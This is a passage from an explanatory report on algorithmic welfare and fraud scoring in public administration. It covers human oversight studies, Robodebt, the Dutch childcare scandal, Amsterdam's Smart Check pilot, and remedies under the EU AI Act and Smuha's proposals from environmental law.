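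| Restore | Repay the money and delete the fraud flag | Recheck every suspension, including those nobody appealed | Reopen unlawful decisions and retrain caseworkers |
| Compensate | Pay for debts, lost time and distress | Pay each member, or fund a service the community chooses | No payment replaces lawful administration |

A measure that works at one level may do nothing at another. For example, repaying the mother and correcting the biased score are separate steps, and doing one does not accomplish the other. Harms to society are the hardest to repair afterwards, which is a good reason to spend more on preventing them.

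### The measures organisations use now

The providers and deployers FRA interviewed were no more systematic about reducing risks to rights than about assessing them, and again concentrated on data protection and bias. It was usually unclear why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it.

Interviewees in employment had the most experience with reducing bias. One deployer replaced applicants' addresses, which can reveal social class, with their distance from the workplace. That may help, but distance still reveals something about class in a city where poorer residents live far from the offices. A better check, from a recruitment expert, is to try to predict each candidate's gender from the remaining data. If this succeeds, the data still contain proxies for gender. The same expert warned that correcting one bias may increase another.

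Some organisations set their systems to produce more false positives, and told staff they had done so, to discourage them from trusting every alert. This could backfire in the city, where every false positive flags an innocent claimant whose income then depends on a caseworker noticing the mistake.

Interviewees relied most on human oversight, where a person checks the system's output and can reject it. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because people may trust the system too much and have biases of their own.

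### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested oversight with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers had measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in a laboratory and used the results to train two recommendation systems, one optimised for accuracy alone and the other for fairness between genders and nationalities. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, some with a recommendation and some without.

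The system built only for accuracy favoured men and Germans. Professionals followed it as readily as the fair system, and their decisions shifted against women and Italians. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The people checking the biased system did not correct it, so any improvement in fairness came from the system's design.

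In a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names or memberships signalled their race. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose the racial groups at equal rates without AI advice, but when a simulated AI favoured one race, they picked candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

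Reviewers may trust software even more when it applies legal rules than when it finds patterns in data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch program that supports decisions about benefits. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a caseworker assumes that Avola simply "implements the law", overlooks an error and refuses a benefit to someone entitled to it. The city's caseworkers could easily make the same assumption.

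The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in a US county. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care. They consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions but were free to ignore it.

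Among children whose cases came with a score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to calculate this because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide. Estimated gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups also halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant.

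These results are compatible with the failures in hiring and lending. Grimon and Mills measured whether a useful score improved people's decisions, while Gaudeul and colleagues measured whether people corrected a biased one. The social workers also had information that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case in a group. The city's caseworkers work alone, spend ninety seconds on each file and have a savings target, so their conditions are much closer to those in which oversight fails.

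Better explanations may help reviewers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement in simulated parole decisions. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few independent researchers have evaluated public-sector systems in actual use. The city should therefore measure how many errors its own reviewers catch, perhaps by adding files with known errors to their ordinary work. Even if they caught nine in ten of the 4,000 mistakes, 400 innocent people would lose their payments.

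### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automation can do without modern AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a simple averaging rule to claim that people had been overpaid benefits. The rule divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, so the program assumed she had earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then calculated a debt for benefits she had been entitled to. The government expected her to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

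In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Compensation cannot repair the loss described by two mothers, who told a royal commission that reported in 2023 that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

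The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learning algorithm, but officials and strict rules caused much of the harm. The tax authority used the algorithm to choose which applications its staff should check, and one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then often demanded back a whole year's allowance because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Investigators also pursued the customers of particular childcare agencies, so not every family came under suspicion because of the algorithm.

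The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. If it recognised all of them, the minimum payments would total about €1.05 billion, not counting the cost of assessing larger losses.

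In both countries, better human judgement at the right moment would have prevented much of the harm. An Australian official could have asked for payslips before claiming a debt, and a Dutch official could have asked for the missing signature. A rule that covers only sophisticated AI would not have applied to Robodebt. FRA similarly wants regulators to interpret the AI Act's definition of AI broadly, so that it covers simple systems.

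### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that would not repeat such scandals. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications. They predicted that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

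Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this training data was a problem from the start because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

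The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in autumn 2021. The council's objections led officials to use fewer variables and drop age. The council also objected to the whole project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, but the city went ahead.

To test for bias, officials compared the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. By another measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. Its flags were wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the time for non-Dutch ones. The city prioritised the first measure because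 it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Officials also tested their own caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. On old applications, this removed most of the gap between nationalities, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, parents who cared for children full time were already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, and the change widened that gap.

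Between June and August 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the model flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was no better at finding incorrect applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

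| Safeguard | What it caught or changed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sensitive characteristics | The model could not use nationality or gender directly | Error rates still differed between groups |
| Consulting claimants | The city used fewer variables | The city did not accept the objection to the project itself |
| Testing for bias | Errors against migrants and men, and the caseworkers' own bias | The city did not check applicants with children |
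| Adjusting the training data | The gap between nationalities narrowed on old applications | The gap for parents grew, and the improvement did not last |
| Outside reviews | Deloitte and other reviewers approved the project | Their approval did not predict how the model would perform |
| Live pilot | More flags, no better detection and new biases | Real applicants faced the model's mistakes |

The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained mostly on suspicious cases. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have corrected this by raising the score at which it flagged someone. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference would be only about 18 people,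 which random variation could plausibly produce. A longer pilot would have resolved this, but it would also have exposed more people to needless investigations.

It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with people. According to the article, a person also reviewed each application, but according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

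People involved in the project drew different lessons from it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks officials used every recommended tool on an idea that was wrong from the start, because nobody should judge citizens by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. He would prefer an algorithm that found people entitled to benefits they had not claimed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that ending the project returned applicants to a process the city knew was biased.

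De Zwart's objection is strongest against a model that brings little benefit. A small amount of fraud may not justify scoring every applicant, but his argument would also count against the child protection score, which apparently prevented injuries. Berkers is right that human decisions need the same scrutiny, but Amsterdam had good reason to drop the model, which would have sent more people to investigators without finding more incorrect applications. The city should also have corrected the caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on that bias but repeatedly postponed it.

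Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, objected that officials had told elected representatives about the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Whether a city should profile applicants at all is a political question that testing for bias cannot settle.

Dutch organisations have since tried to turn such experience into common rules. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a practical guide to profiling algorithms that 35 organisations, including the tax authority, took more than a year to write. Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist who worked on the guide, stresses that an unbiased algorithm also fails if it "delivers no results", and Smart Check would have failed on both bias and results.

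### Remedies for people and groups

Prevention will sometimes fail, and people then need a way to challenge what happened. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide this into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and responding to the decision. People can't start unless they know that an AI system affected them and may have done something wrong. A member of the public in Spain asked FRA's researchers how people who didn't know a system existed were "going to know how to complain".

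The other remedies therefore depend on notice. The city, too, will have to tell people about high-risk systems under Article 26 of the AI Act, but a general notice on a website would not help the mother much. She needs a letter stating that a score contributed to her suspension, which facts counted against her, and how and by when she can appeal. Another of FRA's interviewees suggested including a link to the appeal form in the letter and providing someone who could explain the decision.

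Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The explanation could reveal that the city confused the mother with someone else or misread her income, but the disparity between groups would be visible only if the city published error rates for each group.

In an appeal, someone with the power to change a decision reviews it. Appeals work best when the reviewer did not make the original decision and benefit payments continue during the review. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI. They may have good reason to be sceptical, since someone whose payments stop during a five-month appeal goes without that money for five months even if they win.

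Appeals also do nothing for people who don't file one. If a tenth of the 4,000 wrongly suspended claimants appealed and all of them won, the other 3,600 would get nothing. Once a pattern of mistakes appears, the city should recheck all 5,000 suspensions without waiting for appeals. At €100 per file, this would cost no more than checking them properly in the first place.

Pi and Proctor list five forms of redress. For the mother, restitution would return her missing €4,000, and compensation would cover late fees and distress. Rehabilitation might mean help finding a new flat. Satisfaction could be a public apology that clears her of fraud, and a guarantee of non-repetition would be a binding rule that payments continue until someone has checked the file. Because her neighbours think she cheated, money may be the least important of these to her.

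Group lawsuits help when each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer or when victims cannot prove a pattern alone. Few people who received a demand under Australia's Robodebt scheme could have known that the calculation behind it was unlawful. Australian group actions include everyone who fits the group's description unless they opt out, so the settlement covered people who had never contacted a lawyer.

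EU law is less generous. A 2020 directive lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. But countries may require each consumer to opt in, which excludes people who don't know they were harmed. The directive also covers only claims against traders, so it would help customers of a bank that uses a discriminatory credit score but probably not the city's claimants, who would have to rely on national law.

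### Smuha's proposals from environmental law

None of these remedies works well when a harm affects society but no individual has lost enough to complain. For such cases, Smuha proposes three mechanisms from environmental law, which gives public bodies and the general public ways to intervene.

Public oversight would make organisations meet set standards and let authorities check that they do. Before buying or designing an AI system, a public body would assess its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. Independent auditors would examine the system once it was in use. In the city, residents could have asked about the ninety seconds per file before anyone lost a payment.

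Under public monitoring, an agency would collect independent information on how AI affects society over time, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that researchers already break it into parts. The agency could track how often officials overrule their software, how long appeals take and how many decisions courts overturn.

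The third proposal would give every member of society procedural rights, without requiring them to prove personal harm. People could obtain information about the AI that public authorities use, comment on plans before a decision is made, and go to court if an authority ignored these rights or broke the law. Even a resident who had never claimed a benefit could challenge the city's score.

In 2021, Smuha praised the public enforcement system in the first draft of the AI Act but found no monitoring of effects on society and no procedural rights in it. The final Act comes closer to filling these gaps, though mostly on oversight.

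| Proposal | What EU law now includes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Regulators, fines, rights assessments by certain deployers and published summaries from public bodies | A duty to consult the public or assess harm to democracy separately |
| Public monitoring | A database of high-risk systems, and access to platform data for approved researchers | An agency that tracks AI's effects on society |
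| Procedural rights | Complaints to regulators and a right to an explanation | A general right to comment on plans, or to sue without personal harm |

Article 85, which legislators added after Smuha's article, partly meets her third proposal. Anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they suffered no harm themselves. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the person to a decision on it. Pi and Proctor also count Article 99(10), on judicial remedies against authorities, among the Act's new individual rights. It concerns the authorities' power to impose fines, so in practice it mainly protects companies from unfair penalties.

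Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests when an organisation's documents don't show whether it has broken the law. An equality regulator could use this power to compare the city's error rates if it already had a reason to suspect the city.

National law sometimes goes further. Campaign groups and individuals brought the Dutch SyRI case together, and the court ruled on the legislation without requiring anyone to prove that the system had wrongly accused them. Whether residents of another EU country could do the same depends on that country's rules about who may sue.

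### The objections of cost and delay

Assessments, audits and public comments take money and staff. Amsterdam spent more than half a million euros on a model it never adopted, and many smaller cities could not afford that. If fifty cities each spent as much assessing the same vendor's model, the total would be nearly €27 million. They could share much of the cost by testing the model together and publishing the results. Each city would still have to check how long its own caseworkers spend on a file, because a joint test would not show that.

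Prevention can also cost much less than repair. Amsterdam's entire project cost about as much as the Dutch minimum compensation for 18 parents. But this comparison overstates the case for safeguards, since most systems would never cause a scandal. It supports expensive checks for systems that can take away someone's income or liberty, and much lighter ones for a program that sorts letters by language.

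Delay can also harm people. If using a child protection score prevents a fifth of injury admissions, every year of consultation before it is used leaves some children injured who might have been safe. Giving anyone the right to go to court could lengthen the delay, because opponents could hold up a project with weak claims, as sometimes happens with wind farms and housing. Smuha acknowledges that environmental law has failings and that different societal interests may need different mechanisms.

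Lawmakers could limit the delay by setting short deadlines for comments and letting courts dismiss weak claims early. They could also allow a useful system to start on a small scale while researchers collect evidence. Grimon and Mills did this by giving the social workers scores for some families and not others, so children benefited during the study.
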